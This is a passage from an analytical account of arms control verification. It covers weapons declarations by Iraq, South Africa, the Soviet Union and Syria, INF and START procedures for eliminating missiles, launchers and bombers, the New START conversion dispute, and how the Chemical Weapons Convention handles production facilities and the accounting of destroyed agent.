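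Iraq lied about its biological weapons for four years and obstructed inspectors for longer. But its claim in 2002 that it no longer had such weapons was largely true, and it could not prove this because it had destroyed much of the evidence along with the weapons. An honest government that destroyed its stock this way would have the same problem. An owner who discovers undeclared weapons does better to leave them alone, amend the declaration and wait for inspectors, however embarrassing that is. If the weapons have already been destroyed, the owner should leave the wreckage where it is.

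### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa also dismantled its weapons before telling anyone, yet the IAEA was eventually broadly satisfied. The country had built six simple nuclear devices and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling in 1990, and the work was nearly complete when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The government gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn, but de Klerk did not reveal the bombs until March 1993. The only independent check during the dismantling came from Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor whom the government had appointed as auditor.

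The IAEA's work was much easier because all the highly enriched uranium for the devices came from a single pilot plant, whose operators had kept their records. Enrichment divides natural uranium into a small amount of product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with little of it left. No uranium-235 is lost in the process, so inspectors who know how much went in and how much remains in the tails can subtract to find how much should be in the product, then compare that with what the owner declared.

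The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, who worked on the case, describe in a 1995 *IAEA Bulletin* article how the Agency went back to the operating records to resolve it. The Agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. Inspectors also used records to trace the uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to the state arms company Armscor and back. They interviewed staff, examined leftover components and watched South Africa make two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable.

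A finding of "consistent with" leaves a margin of error. Suppose a plant has made 500 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, using about 218 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of product and leaving tails that contain 0.30% uranium-235. If inspectors misjudge the average tails content by 0.05 percentage points, their estimate of the product will be wrong by about 60 kilograms. A South African device used roughly 55 kilograms, so the error could hide enough material for a bomb. An error of 0.01 points could hide only about a fifth of that amount. The accuracy of the old tails measurements therefore limited what anyone could conclude in 1993.

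The Agency reported only that it had found no indication that South Africa's inventory was incomplete or that its weapons programme had survived. Inspectors in Iraq could not say the same about anthrax. South Africa's material had come through one plant with good records, and its government let inspectors go almost anywhere they asked. Politics probably helped too, since few governments in 1993 believed that de Klerk was hiding a bomb.

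### The missiles that were not on the list

Between August 1988 and July 1989, the Soviet Union eliminated its declared SS-12 and SS-23 missiles, the two shorter-range types covered by the INF Treaty. The American inspection agency confirmed that all 239 declared SS-23s were gone, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s of its own, and more then came to light in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, with 24 in each country. If that is right, the Soviet declaration omitted almost a quarter of the 311 SS-23s that the Soviet Union had built and not used up.

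American intelligence had noticed nothing, and *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde 1990) sets out how little Washington knew. A Pentagon publication of 1988 had put the Soviet inventory at "over 75". The Soviet Union declared 200 missiles when it signed the treaty and 239 when the treaty took effect, and the United States had no good figure of its own to check either number against. Early reports from Eastern Europe suggested up to 100 missiles, then fewer than 50. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a sceptic about arms control, complained that the Americans had to take the owners' word for how many missiles there were.

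Moscow replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty and that the new owners were not parties to it. The treaty's wording made this a strong argument, because each side had promised to eliminate "its" missiles and only the Soviet Union and the United States had signed. Even Hyde accepted that a transfer before December 1987 would technically not be a violation.

Washington had understood that all SS-23s would be declared and destroyed, so it accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith. "Why didn't they come back to us on this earlier", a senior American official asked in the Los Angeles Times (1990). Soviet negotiators had also objected loudly to West Germany's Pershing 1A missiles, which likewise belonged to an ally outside the treaty, and West Germany had promised to scrap them to save the agreement.

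Soviet forces had moved SS-23s into East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1984 and 1985, but a missile on an ally's territory could still belong to the Soviet army, so it was important to know when the missiles had changed hands. Hyde doubted that anyone could now establish that date from old intelligence. American officials also disagreed about the motive. Some thought the missiles had been left out of the accounting by mistake, while others suspected a deliberate hedge.

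The charge of bad faith seems fair to me only in the sense that the Soviet side must have known what the Americans assumed.

 Soviet negotiators revised the SS-23 figure in 1988 and had an obvious occasion to mention the rest.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which then prepared Washington's compliance reports, listed the transfers as a concern in 1991. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a State Department paper, says that the early INF problems were all eventually resolved. East Germany's last SS-23 was destroyed in November 1991, after German unification, and the Czech Republic finished destroying its missiles in 1996. Slovakia and Bulgaria resisted American pressure, citing cost, the environment and national security, and kept theirs until 2000 and 2002 respectively. INF inspectors verified none of the destruction, because the missiles had never come under the treaty.

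A better declaration would have listed every SS-23 ever made and what had become of each one. The Soviet Union would then have had to list the 72 missiles as given away or tell a direct lie.

### Syria's declaration, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Ghouta area near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the destruction of the declared stock but never accepted that the declaration was complete. Its doubts looked justified after sarin killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible.

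The OPCW's specialists spent a decade comparing Syria's statements with samples, documents and interviews. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration, and each amendment tended to raise new questions. The specialists opened 26 issues, and 19 were still unresolved in March 2026, according to Skai's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek report of a Security Council briefing. The OPCW feared that the unresolved issues involved large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

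After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors had a host government that wanted them to succeed, and they learned how much there was to search. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a meeting record from January 2026, lists 26 declared sites and more than 100 others that may have been involved with chemical weapons. By March, inspectors had visited more than 20 places and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents.

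Inspectors still faced obstacles despite the new Syrian government's goodwill. El Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث ملف الأسلحة الكيميائية في سوريا وسط دعوات لمواصلة التحقيقات*, an Egyptian report on the March briefing, quotes Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW mission leader, who warned that the government lacked full knowledge of the old programme. Mines and unexploded bombs made many sites dangerous, and regional tensions had stopped visits for a time. Near Aleppo, inspectors found containers for precursor chemicals and evidence of 75 undeclared cylinders. The Syrian authorities said that someone had since removed the cylinders and destroyed them in a scrapyard, so inspectors had to verify destruction they had not seen, as in Iraq.

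In May 2026, inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs (Guldogan, 2026, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*). UN News' *Syria* adds that the cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By June the new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and arranged 32 visits. France told the Security Council that the find was only beginning to reveal the hidden programme, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

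This time, Syria added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration before they were destroyed, and OPCW teams verified their complete destruction in August. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, gave these figures on 24 November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency. She called this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Ibrahim gives no figure for the rockets. In early November, another OPCW team had identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. The OPCW and the Syrian government have agreed to work faster through what remains.

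## Destroying missiles and launchers in front of inspectors

Once the other side has a declaration to count against, the owner can start destroying the listed items. The INF Treaty regulated this work in great detail. The stated aims of its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) were that inspectors could determine the type and number of items destroyed (the claim of identity) and that the owner could not restore them (the claim of irreversibility).

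### From notice to signature

According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official history, neither country could destroy a missile or launcher unless an inspection team was there to record it. Iraq's secret demolitions in 1991 show why such a rule is worth the delay it causes. The country destroying its weapons first gave 30 days' notice of the elimination site and estimated starting date. The other country then gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. It could send up to 20 inspectors, twice as many as for a baseline visit, and they stayed until the scheduled destruction was complete.

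Just before the work began, an inspector confirmed and recorded the type and number of the items. Soviet crews kept the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, in a launch canister, the closed tube it was fired from. The protocol allowed the Soviet Union to blow up the missile inside the canister. Inspectors had the right to look inside first, because afterwards they might have had trouble telling the remains of a missile from those of a dummy.

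At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors spent about an hour asking why some training versions of an American cruise missile looked different from one another. On another visit, they found launch canisters that differed by 20 inches from those in the treaty's official photographs. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted them, thought they suspected the United States of having more models than it had declared. Boyd and the base staff explained that the training missiles had different uses, and the inspectors noted the variation in their report without calling it a treaty problem.

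A ballistic missile has one or more stages, each with its own motor. The owner could destroy a solid-fuel stage by blowing it up or burning it. To burn one, American workers bolted it to a test stand and fired the motor. Engineers test rocket motors the same way, so the protocol banned instruments that would collect data from the burn. An inspector checked the stage for instruments and then had to keep it in view until the burn ended, which also prevented anyone from swapping the stage after the check.

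Burning left a hollow motor case and a nozzle, which a factory might have reused. The owner had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up whatever remained, and crush or flatten the missile's front section. The owner's representative and the leader of the inspection team then signed a confirmation of the type and number of items destroyed.

### Cutting up an SS-20 launcher

The SS-20's launcher was a large vehicle that carried the missile, raised it upright and fired it. The protocol lists six steps for destroying a launcher. It does not give the reasons for them, but most are easy to work out.

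1. Workers removed the erector-launcher mechanism, which raised the missile. Without it, the vehicle could carry a missile but could not stand it up to fire.
2. They cut every component of that mechanism into two roughly equal pieces, away from the assembly joints. A cut at a joint would only have taken the mechanism apart, and a mechanic could have bolted it together again. Requiring equal pieces stopped the owner from trimming a few centimetres off one end.
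3. They removed the launch support equipment, including the instrument compartments on the outside of the vehicle, which deprived a crew of the means to prepare a launch.
4. They cut off the mountings for the erector and for the levelling supports, the legs that steadied the vehicle. A spare erector from a warehouse would then have had nothing to attach to.
5. They cut the levelling supports in two, again away from the joints, so that nobody could put the old ones back.
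6. They cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. A photograph in Harahan's history shows soldiers removing this section, which the caption calls the trunnion block. A trunnion is a pivot, so the cut removed the part on which a new erector would have had to turn. It also gave inspectors a length they could check with a tape measure.

The Soviet vehicle could still be driven after all this, but American workers had to cut the chassis of each Pershing II launcher in half. The Soviet Union was allowed to keep its vehicles drivable because it wanted to use old military vehicles for civilian work, at least according to the American government's explanation of a similar rule in START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms.

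The same document, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*, reports that after finishing the INF procedures on SS-23 launchers, the Soviets welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. They may only have wanted longer trucks, and the analysis does not accuse them of rebuilding launchers, but the welding undid one of the cuts. The START negotiators kept the 0.78-metre rule for road-mobile launchers and added that the owner had to cut the removed piece in half and could never attach anything that made the chassis longer.

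### What the owner could keep

Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and parts of the guidance system. The protocol gives no reason, but several are obvious. The designs of both components were closely guarded, and the owner would not have wanted a rival's inspectors to examine them. Blowing up a missile with its warhead inside could have scattered plutonium over the site. The components were also valuable, and the United States later rebuilt Pershing II warheads as B61 bombs.

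Inspectors could therefore confirm that the missile was gone, but not what had become of its warhead or guidance components. This was tolerable in a treaty about missiles, because a stored warhead cannot hit a target 5,000 kilometres away until its owner finds another way to deliver it. An owner that kept these parts would still have a head start if it decided to build new missiles.

START took the same approach. The owner had to remove the reentry vehicles, the casings that hold the warheads, before inspectors arrived to confirm what the missile was. According to the official analysis, the treaty placed no further restrictions on the use of the reentry vehicles. Confirming that a warhead has been dismantled is much harder, because inspectors must do it without seeing the warhead's design.

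### Destruction by launching

Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by firing them during the treaty's first six months. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s, about a ninth of its declared total, from Chita and Kansk in the east of the country, and American inspectors watched every launch. The United States did not use this option.

Destroying missiles by launching them is quick and leaves very little to restore, but a launch can serve as a missile test or military training. Most of the protocol's conditions limited those benefits. An inspector confirmed the type of missile by eye just before the launch. The owner had to fire from a designated elimination site into an existing impact area, one missile at a time, with at least six hours between launches. Every stage had to ignite. The owner could not collect or transmit flight data, apart from unencrypted data for range safety, and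 could not use the missile as a target for an interceptor. Even under these rules, Soviet officers could see whether their old missiles still worked.

### The results

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The totals below come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), and the methods come from the elimination protocol.

| Missile | Owner | Number destroyed | Main permitted methods |
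|---|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | Explosion or burning |
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | Explosion, burning or launching |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | Explosion or burning |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | 149 | Cutting off nozzles, cutting fuel tanks in two |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | Cutting the airframe lengthwise |
| SS-5 | Soviet Union | 6 | Cutting off nozzles, cutting fuel tanks in two |
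| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | 443 | Cutting the airframe lengthwise |
| Pershing II | United States | 234 | Explosion or burning |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | Explosion or burning |

The parties had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest. Both finished early, although the Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy. It eliminated its last declared SS-23 in October 1989, a month before the first deadline, and its last SS-20s in May 1991, less than three weeks before the second.

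The treaty also prevented either side from keeping a large lead until the end. By the start of the 29th month, each side could keep only enough deployed intermediate-range launchers for missiles carrying 171 warheads. For the Soviet Union, that meant at most 57 launchers for its three-warhead SS-20s.

The number of inspections is less certain. Harahan counts 129 American teams sent to watch eliminations between 1988 and 1991, and 64 American teams that escorted Soviet inspectors doing the same. The On-Site Inspection Agency's later report gives 137 American elimination inspections and 109 Soviet or Russian ones as of June 1994. Both accounts come from the same agency, and neither explains the difference. With either count of American inspections, a team saw about 14 missiles destroyed per visit on average.

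None of these figures includes the 72 SS-23s in Eastern Europe.

### START: choosing when to send inspectors

START reduced long-range nuclear forces without abolishing them. A country might want to keep an aircraft or submarine without its nuclear role, so the treaty had rules for conversion as well as elimination. The US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) also called for inspectors more selectively than the INF rules had.

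Inspectors read each mobile missile's serial identifier before work began, then watched the entire destruction of the missile and its launcher. If they couldn't tell what was in a canister, the owner had to resolve the doubt, by removing the missile if necessary. Soviet negotiators had resisted making removal compulsory, arguing that the solid fuel became dangerous outside its temperature-controlled tube. Inspectors could instead look through maintenance hatches or holes cut for the purpose.

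A heavy bomber is harder to hide during dismantling. The owner had to sever the tail, separate the wings and cut the remaining fuselage in two where the wings had joined it, making the tail and fuselage cuts at places that were "obviously not an assembly joint". The owner had to finish within 60 days, then leave the wreckage in the open for 90 days or until inspectors had seen it. According to the official analysis, inspectors did not watch the whole job because it took too long and satellites could follow most of it. They could come at the end or, for bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, at the beginning to confirm the type.

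For submarines, the negotiators relied on satellites. The owner could remove the entire missile section or cut out the launch tubes together with the surrounding hull. With the second method, the submarine had to stay in view for at least ten days after the owner announced that the work was finished. Otherwise the owner might have left the old ribs in place or started rebuilding the missile compartment as soon as satellite observation ended. Owners also destroyed missile silos under satellite observation, but those methods belong with the destruction of fixed structures.

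Converting a bomber required much less metalwork. The owner modified the weapons bays and outside attachment points so that they could not carry the prohibited arms. It then had to move the aircraft directly to a viewing site, without flying it, and leave it there for up to 20 days for the other side to inspect. The wording did not specify how long the aircraft had to remain unable to carry the arms or how much work it should take to reverse the conversion.

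### New START and the disputed conversions

New START, which took effect in 2011, kept that ambiguity and extended it to submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) calls its rules "far less demanding" than START's. They were also cheaper to follow. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the ceilings as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The ceiling of 800 was meant to prevent breakout, in which a country keeps many empty launchers and bombers in reserve and rearms quickly if the treaty collapses.

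The United States met the limits partly by conversion. It disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all. *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (Kristensen, 2018) reports that the Navy deactivated 20 of them in the last six months of the reductions, which ended in September 2017. By Russia's count, the United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

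In February 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that these 97 launchers and bombers, about an eighth of the overall ceiling, were incapable of nuclear use. Russia also objected that the United States had left four launch silos out of the count by relabelling them as "training silos", a category that did not exist in the treaty.

*New START controversies* (2018), an analysis of the dispute, reports that the Navy apparently disabled the tubes by removing the gas generators that push a missile out and bolting the covers shut. Both steps are reversible. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes a 2018 Russian letter about the bombers. According to the letter, the Air Force removed a switch and a connection box used to enable nuclear weapons, then fitted a plate to block the switch, removed cable connectors and capped the wires.

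The United States replied that New START did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could use its inspection rights to check that the tubes were still disabled. An owner who put a gas generator back would have risked an inspection at any time.

The treaty's text partly supports each side. A party had to carry out a conversion so that the other side could "confirm the results", and had to give a demonstration if the procedure was ambiguous, but the treaty did not say that the demonstration had to convince anyone. The analyst writing in 2018 at first thought that Russia probably had a point, and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He became less sure after finding that the protocol let the owner choose among several procedures, including removing a gas generator. As he understood it, the treaty specified few procedures partly because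 Russia had complained about the cost of START's rules.

The United States seems to have had the stronger argument on the wording, but Russia had the better case on breakout, because the American answer depended on inspections that would end with the treaty. In 2017 the parties considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement, but they never issued it. They extended the treaty in 2021 without resolving the dispute.

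The United States also had a complaint after Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sending the required data. The US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says that Washington lost a principal means of learning about Russian eliminations and conversions when the notifications stopped.

When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Russia was offering to keep observing the limits if the United States did the same. El Español's *Los planes de rearme nuclear de EEUU tras el fin del tratado* (2026) reports that President Trump refused and wanted a new treaty that would include China. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that within a week the US Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. Semafor does not say which tubes the missiles went into, but they most likely went into the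 disabled ones.

The Air Force told TWZ that it could make its whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) says Congress mandated this reconversion, but TWZ reports that the law only authorises it.

### Tanks, guns and aircraft in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, applied the same approach to ordinary weapons. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. By the end of the reduction period in November 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, and each had the right to inspect the others' work.

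Because there were so many items to destroy, the treaty had to allow cheap methods. An owner could cut up a tank's gun and parts of its hull, blow the tank up, or drop a heavy steel ball on it until the hull cracked in at least three places. The owner could cut an aircraft's fuselage into three pieces away from the assembly joints, or crush it until its height, width or length had shrunk by at least 30%. Any inspector could check these results without knowing how the weapon worked.

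The treaty's geographic boundary was easier to exploit than its rules for destroying weapons. Before signing it, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It later promised to destroy or convert some of them, but the main treaty gave inspectors no right to go there.

### The test of irreversibility

All these cuts can be judged by comparing two costs:

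irreversibility = cost of restoring the item ÷ cost of making a new one

A value near zero means the owner has given up almost nothing, and above one, more cutting adds little. The same comparison is needed for time, because an owner in a crisis may not care about cost.

*Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reports the Air Force's estimate for restoring nuclear capability to about 30 aircraft, which works out at $150,000 each. That is less than a thousandth of the price of a new heavy bomber, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An official in the bomber programme called the work "relatively easy". Adam Smith, a senior Democrat in Congress, thought it would cost a great deal more, but even at a hundred times the estimate, converting a B-52 would cost far less than buying a new bomber.

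The time comparison is less lopsided. The Air Force expected to start within a month of the treaty's expiry and finish by 2029, but it planned to do the work during regular depot maintenance, which is scheduled about two years ahead. A government that thought war was close could presumably move faster, so the test should use the shortest time the owner could manage.

A burned and crushed SS-20 is at the other end of the scale, because its owner would have to build another missile. The launcher falls in between. Suppose a new launcher costs $10 million, with $4 million for the vehicle and $6 million for the launching equipment. An owner with a shortened vehicle would have to buy new equipment and perhaps spend another $1 million on the chassis, giving a ratio of 0.7. If the treaty had let the owner unbolt the old equipment and keep it, reassembly might cost only $500,000 and the ratio would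 fall to 0.05, so most of the protection comes from cutting the removed parts.

The cost of making a new item can be misleading too. An owner that has kept the warhead and guidance system needs to build only the rest of the missile, so the ratio might be above one simply because new missiles have become cheap. The owner can also build sooner if the factory is still running. At Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20s, workers went on assembling a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, while American inspectors monitored the factory gate.

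## Destroying or disabling whole facilities

The INF Treaty let the Votkinsk factory keep working but required both countries to demolish some buildings where they stood. These included the garages where Soviet crews kept SS-20 launchers, which had sliding roofs so that crews could fire the missiles without driving out, and the shelters on the launch pads of some American Pershing IIs. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, the owner had to take down the superstructure and remove it from its base, then dig up the foundation or blow it up. The remains had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until the other side had inspected them.

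Nobody had to watch the demolition, because a building's coordinates identify it and inspectors don't need a chain of custody to know they have the right one. Breaking up the foundation stopped the owner from putting a new shed on the old base within a few days, and leaving it exposed stopped anyone from hiding a half-broken base under soil. If no inspector came, though, the other side had only overhead images, which show that concrete is broken but not how far down.

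START applied the same idea to missile silos. The owner removed or destroyed the door, then dug out the silo to a depth of at least eight metres or used explosives to destroy it to a depth of at least six. The owner had to leave the hole visible to satellites for 90 days before filling it in. The lower part of the shaft survived, but digging a new silo would probably have been as easy as restoring the old one.

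### Demolish, strip, seal or convert

Silos and launcher garages have only one use. A chemical plant or a reactor is harder to deal with, because most of what is inside could also serve a permitted purpose, and the owner will want to keep it.

Demolition is the easiest option to verify, because the result stays visible on the ground and in satellite images for years. It is also the most wasteful. It destroys evidence that inspectors may still need, and at a contaminated site it can spread hazardous material.

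The owner can instead remove or wreck the few pieces of equipment that are hardest to replace and leave the building alone. This costs less and may delay a restart just as long, because a country can put up a building much faster than it can make a reactor vessel. Iran agreed to a version of this at Arak, where it took out the reactor's core vessel and filled it with concrete. Inspectors must understand the process well enough to pick the right pieces and must know whether the owner has spares.

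Filling or sealing suits places that are underground or too dangerous to enter. Iraq used concrete to seal the remains of old chemical weapons in two bunkers at Al Muthanna, one of which had been damaged by a bomb in 1991, and international inspectors accepted the work as complete in 2018. In Syria, the government wanted to seal seven hangars and five tunnels, while the United States wanted to demolish them. After months of argument, the parties agreed in 2014 to raze the hangars and seal the tunnels. The agreement included monitoring equipment to show whether anyone reopened the tunnels, which is necessary because the space behind a plug still exists.

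Conversion lets the owner keep a working plant, and may be the only option an owner with thousands of employees at a site will accept. But inspectors have to keep coming back to check what the plant is making.

### What counts as a chemical weapons factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for making these choices. They cover any equipment, and any building housing it, that a state designed, built or used to make or fill chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, so a plant that switched from making them to making fertiliser in 1960 still counts as a chemical weapons production facility.

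Making a nerve agent takes a long series of reactions, and the early ones produce chemicals with ordinary uses. The drafters therefore applied the convention to what it calls the final technological stage, where the material in the running plant would include a Schedule 1 chemical. Schedule 1 lists toxic chemicals, and their closest precursors, that have little or no peaceful use. The rule also covers stages involving any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year, as well as machines and buildings for filling weapons.

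There are exceptions for plants that could make less than a tonne, for plants where a listed chemical is an unavoidable by-product that makes up no more than 3% of the output, and for one small facility per country that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes such as research.

The convention divides the contents of a factory into specialised and standard equipment. Specialised equipment includes the main production train (the reactors and the apparatus for separating and purifying the product), filling machines, and anything that has touched the agent or would touch it in operation. It also includes items built to a higher standard than ordinary industry needs, such as corrosion-resistant vessels of high-nickel alloy or unusual air filters. Standard equipment is what any chemical works would have, such as fire extinguishers. The convention divides buildings into the same two groups.

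OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the part of the convention's annex that governs this work, requires the owner of a plant to destroy both kinds of equipment and both kinds of building. The distinction matters more for what the owner must declare at the start. The declaration must include an inventory of buildings, specialised equipment and any spare parts for that equipment, so an owner who left out a second reactor stored in a warehouse would be making a false declaration. States must also declare production equipment that they have sent to or received from other countries since 1946, whereas the INF Treaty had no such rule for the SS-23s.

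### From closure to confirmation

A state has 90 days after joining to close its factories. It disconnects the production equipment and fits solid plates, called blind flanges, to the pipes so that nothing can flow in or out of the process vessels. It also cuts the road and rail links for heavy transport, except those needed for agreed work. The owner may continue maintenance for safety but may not replace process equipment.

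OPCW inspectors arrive within the next 30 days. They confirm that production has stopped, check the inventory, attach seals and install devices that would reveal a restart or the removal of a listed item. Until the plant is destroyed, they can return up to four times a year on 48 hours' notice, and they choose which items to examine.

At least 180 days before demolition begins, the owner submits a detailed plan. It must include a timetable, a site layout, a diagram of the chemical process, an inventory of everything to be destroyed, a proposed way of checking each item and a description of the inspectors' living quarters. OPCW staff use it to write a verification plan. The owner and the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states, should agree on both plans at least 60 days before work starts.

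If they cannot agree on how to verify the destruction, the inspectors monitor it continuously, in person and with instruments. This default gives the owner a reason to accept a lighter arrangement, because refusing every proposal leads to the most intrusive one. A second rule prevents a dispute about methods from delaying the parts of the plan that nobody objects to. Both rules would have helped the commissaries at Dunkirk.

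Inspectors watch the work and check items off against the inventory. Once the owner declares that every item is gone, the OPCW confirms the declaration, removes its instruments and ends regular inspections of the site.

The convention also prevents an owner from demolishing old sheds first and keeping its best plant until last. It measures progress by production capacity, in tonnes of agent a year. The original parties had ten years, divided into three periods, to destroy factories for Schedule 1 chemicals, with a limit on the capacity that could remain after each period. When an owner destroyed a plant's share of capacity, it also had to destroy any other weapons facility that had supplied the plant or filled its product into munitions.

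### Conversion to permitted use

The convention allows an owner to keep a factory only in exceptional cases of compelling need. The owner must apply, explaining the economic case, what the plant will make and how the changes will prevent it from becoming a weapons factory on standby. Inspectors visit, the OPCW's director-general makes a recommendation, and the conference of all member states decides.

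The distinction between specialised and standard equipment matters most in conversion. The owner must destroy all the specialised equipment and remove whatever distinguishes the buildings from ordinary industrial ones, but may keep the standard equipment. Afterwards the plant may not make, process or use any Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemical. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that weapons makers can use but that also have some legitimate uses. Other highly toxic products need special permission.

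The convention requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other civilian plant that does not use Schedule 1 chemicals. This is close to the threshold of irreversibility that researchers proposed for nuclear disarmament. It also limits what anyone can ask of conversion, because a country with a large chemical industry has many plants it could adapt, and the former weapons plant only has to be as hard to adapt as those.

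For ten years after a plant is converted, inspectors may enter it at any time without hindrance, see every area and take samples. The Executive Council then decides what checks should continue. Inspectors make no regular visits to a demolished plant once its destruction is confirmed, so an owner who chooses conversion keeps the buildings but accepts at least another decade of inspection.

The deadline for conversion was originally six years after the convention took effect in 1997. Libya joined in 2004, after the deadline had passed, and wanted to turn its weapons plant at Rabta into a pharmaceutical factory. The members changed the rule to let states that joined late apply for conversion. Keeping the original deadline would have forced Libya to demolish buildings that it could use to make medicine, and might have discouraged other states from joining.

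According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), 14 states had declared 97 production facilities by August 2025. Thirteen states had destroyed 74 of them and five had converted the other 23, so four states must have done both. This work ended in 2018, according to a United Nations conference paper. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria added a production facility to its declaration in June 2026, which raised the total.

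### Destroying the agent and balancing the account

Verifying the destruction of chemical weapons presented a different problem from verifying the destruction of the factories, because incinerating a nerve agent leaves no sawn barrel or crushed missile to inspect. Inspectors have to judge the process while it is running, and they have a right to be at the plant throughout the active phase of destruction. The Chemical Weapons Convention accepts any process that turns the chemical, essentially irreversibly, into something unsuitable for weapons, but it bans burial, dumping at sea and burning in open pits.

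Nobody wants to stand next to a leaking sarin rocket. At the American plants, machines punched holes in the munitions and drained them behind sealed walls, and inspectors could follow the work on cameras and read the plant's instruments. They could count the munitions going in, have samples of the liquid analysed to confirm what it was, and compare the weight of agent with the declaration. The comparison is a mass balance:

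declared agent = agent fed in + residue in the munitions + samples + unexplained difference

Suppose a state declares 1,000 shells with 3 kilograms of agent in each, for a total of 3,000 kilograms. The plant drains 2,800 kilograms and feeds it to the incinerator. Some agent has thickened over the decades and sticks to the inside of the shells. The plant weighs a sample of the drained shells, compares them with clean ones and estimates the residue at 180 kilograms, which a separate furnace will burn. Laboratory samples use one kilogram. That leaves 19 kilograms unexplained, or about 0.6% of the declared amount.

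If the original factory filled its shells to within 1%, this difference means little, but a gap of 200 kilograms would need an explanation. Someone might have siphoned off agent before the shells arrived, the shells might have leaked, or a clerk might have rounded up the figure in 1955. Inspectors cannot tell from the balance which of these happened. They also need chemical analysis, because an owner could otherwise feed in water of the right weight. Tests of the waste are needed to confirm that the agent has broken down.

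Small errors become serious in a large stock. The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, and 1% of that is almost 300 tonnes. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of batches, but a scale that always reads 1% high would create a surplus in the records that could hide a real loss. Checking the accuracy of the scales is therefore as important as recording the weights.

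The last declared munition was an American rocket filled with sarin, which the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed by all countries at 72,304.34 tonnes. The original deadline was 2007, and the final extension ran out in 2012. Protecting workers and neighbours was much harder and more expensive than the negotiators had expected.

Continuous presence also took a lot of inspectors' time. NACWC's *Destruction*, a page by India's national authority for the convention, counts 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction plants and 236,150 inspector-days. That is a little over three inspector-days per tonne. The page also reports that seven of the 23 converted factories were still under monitoring.

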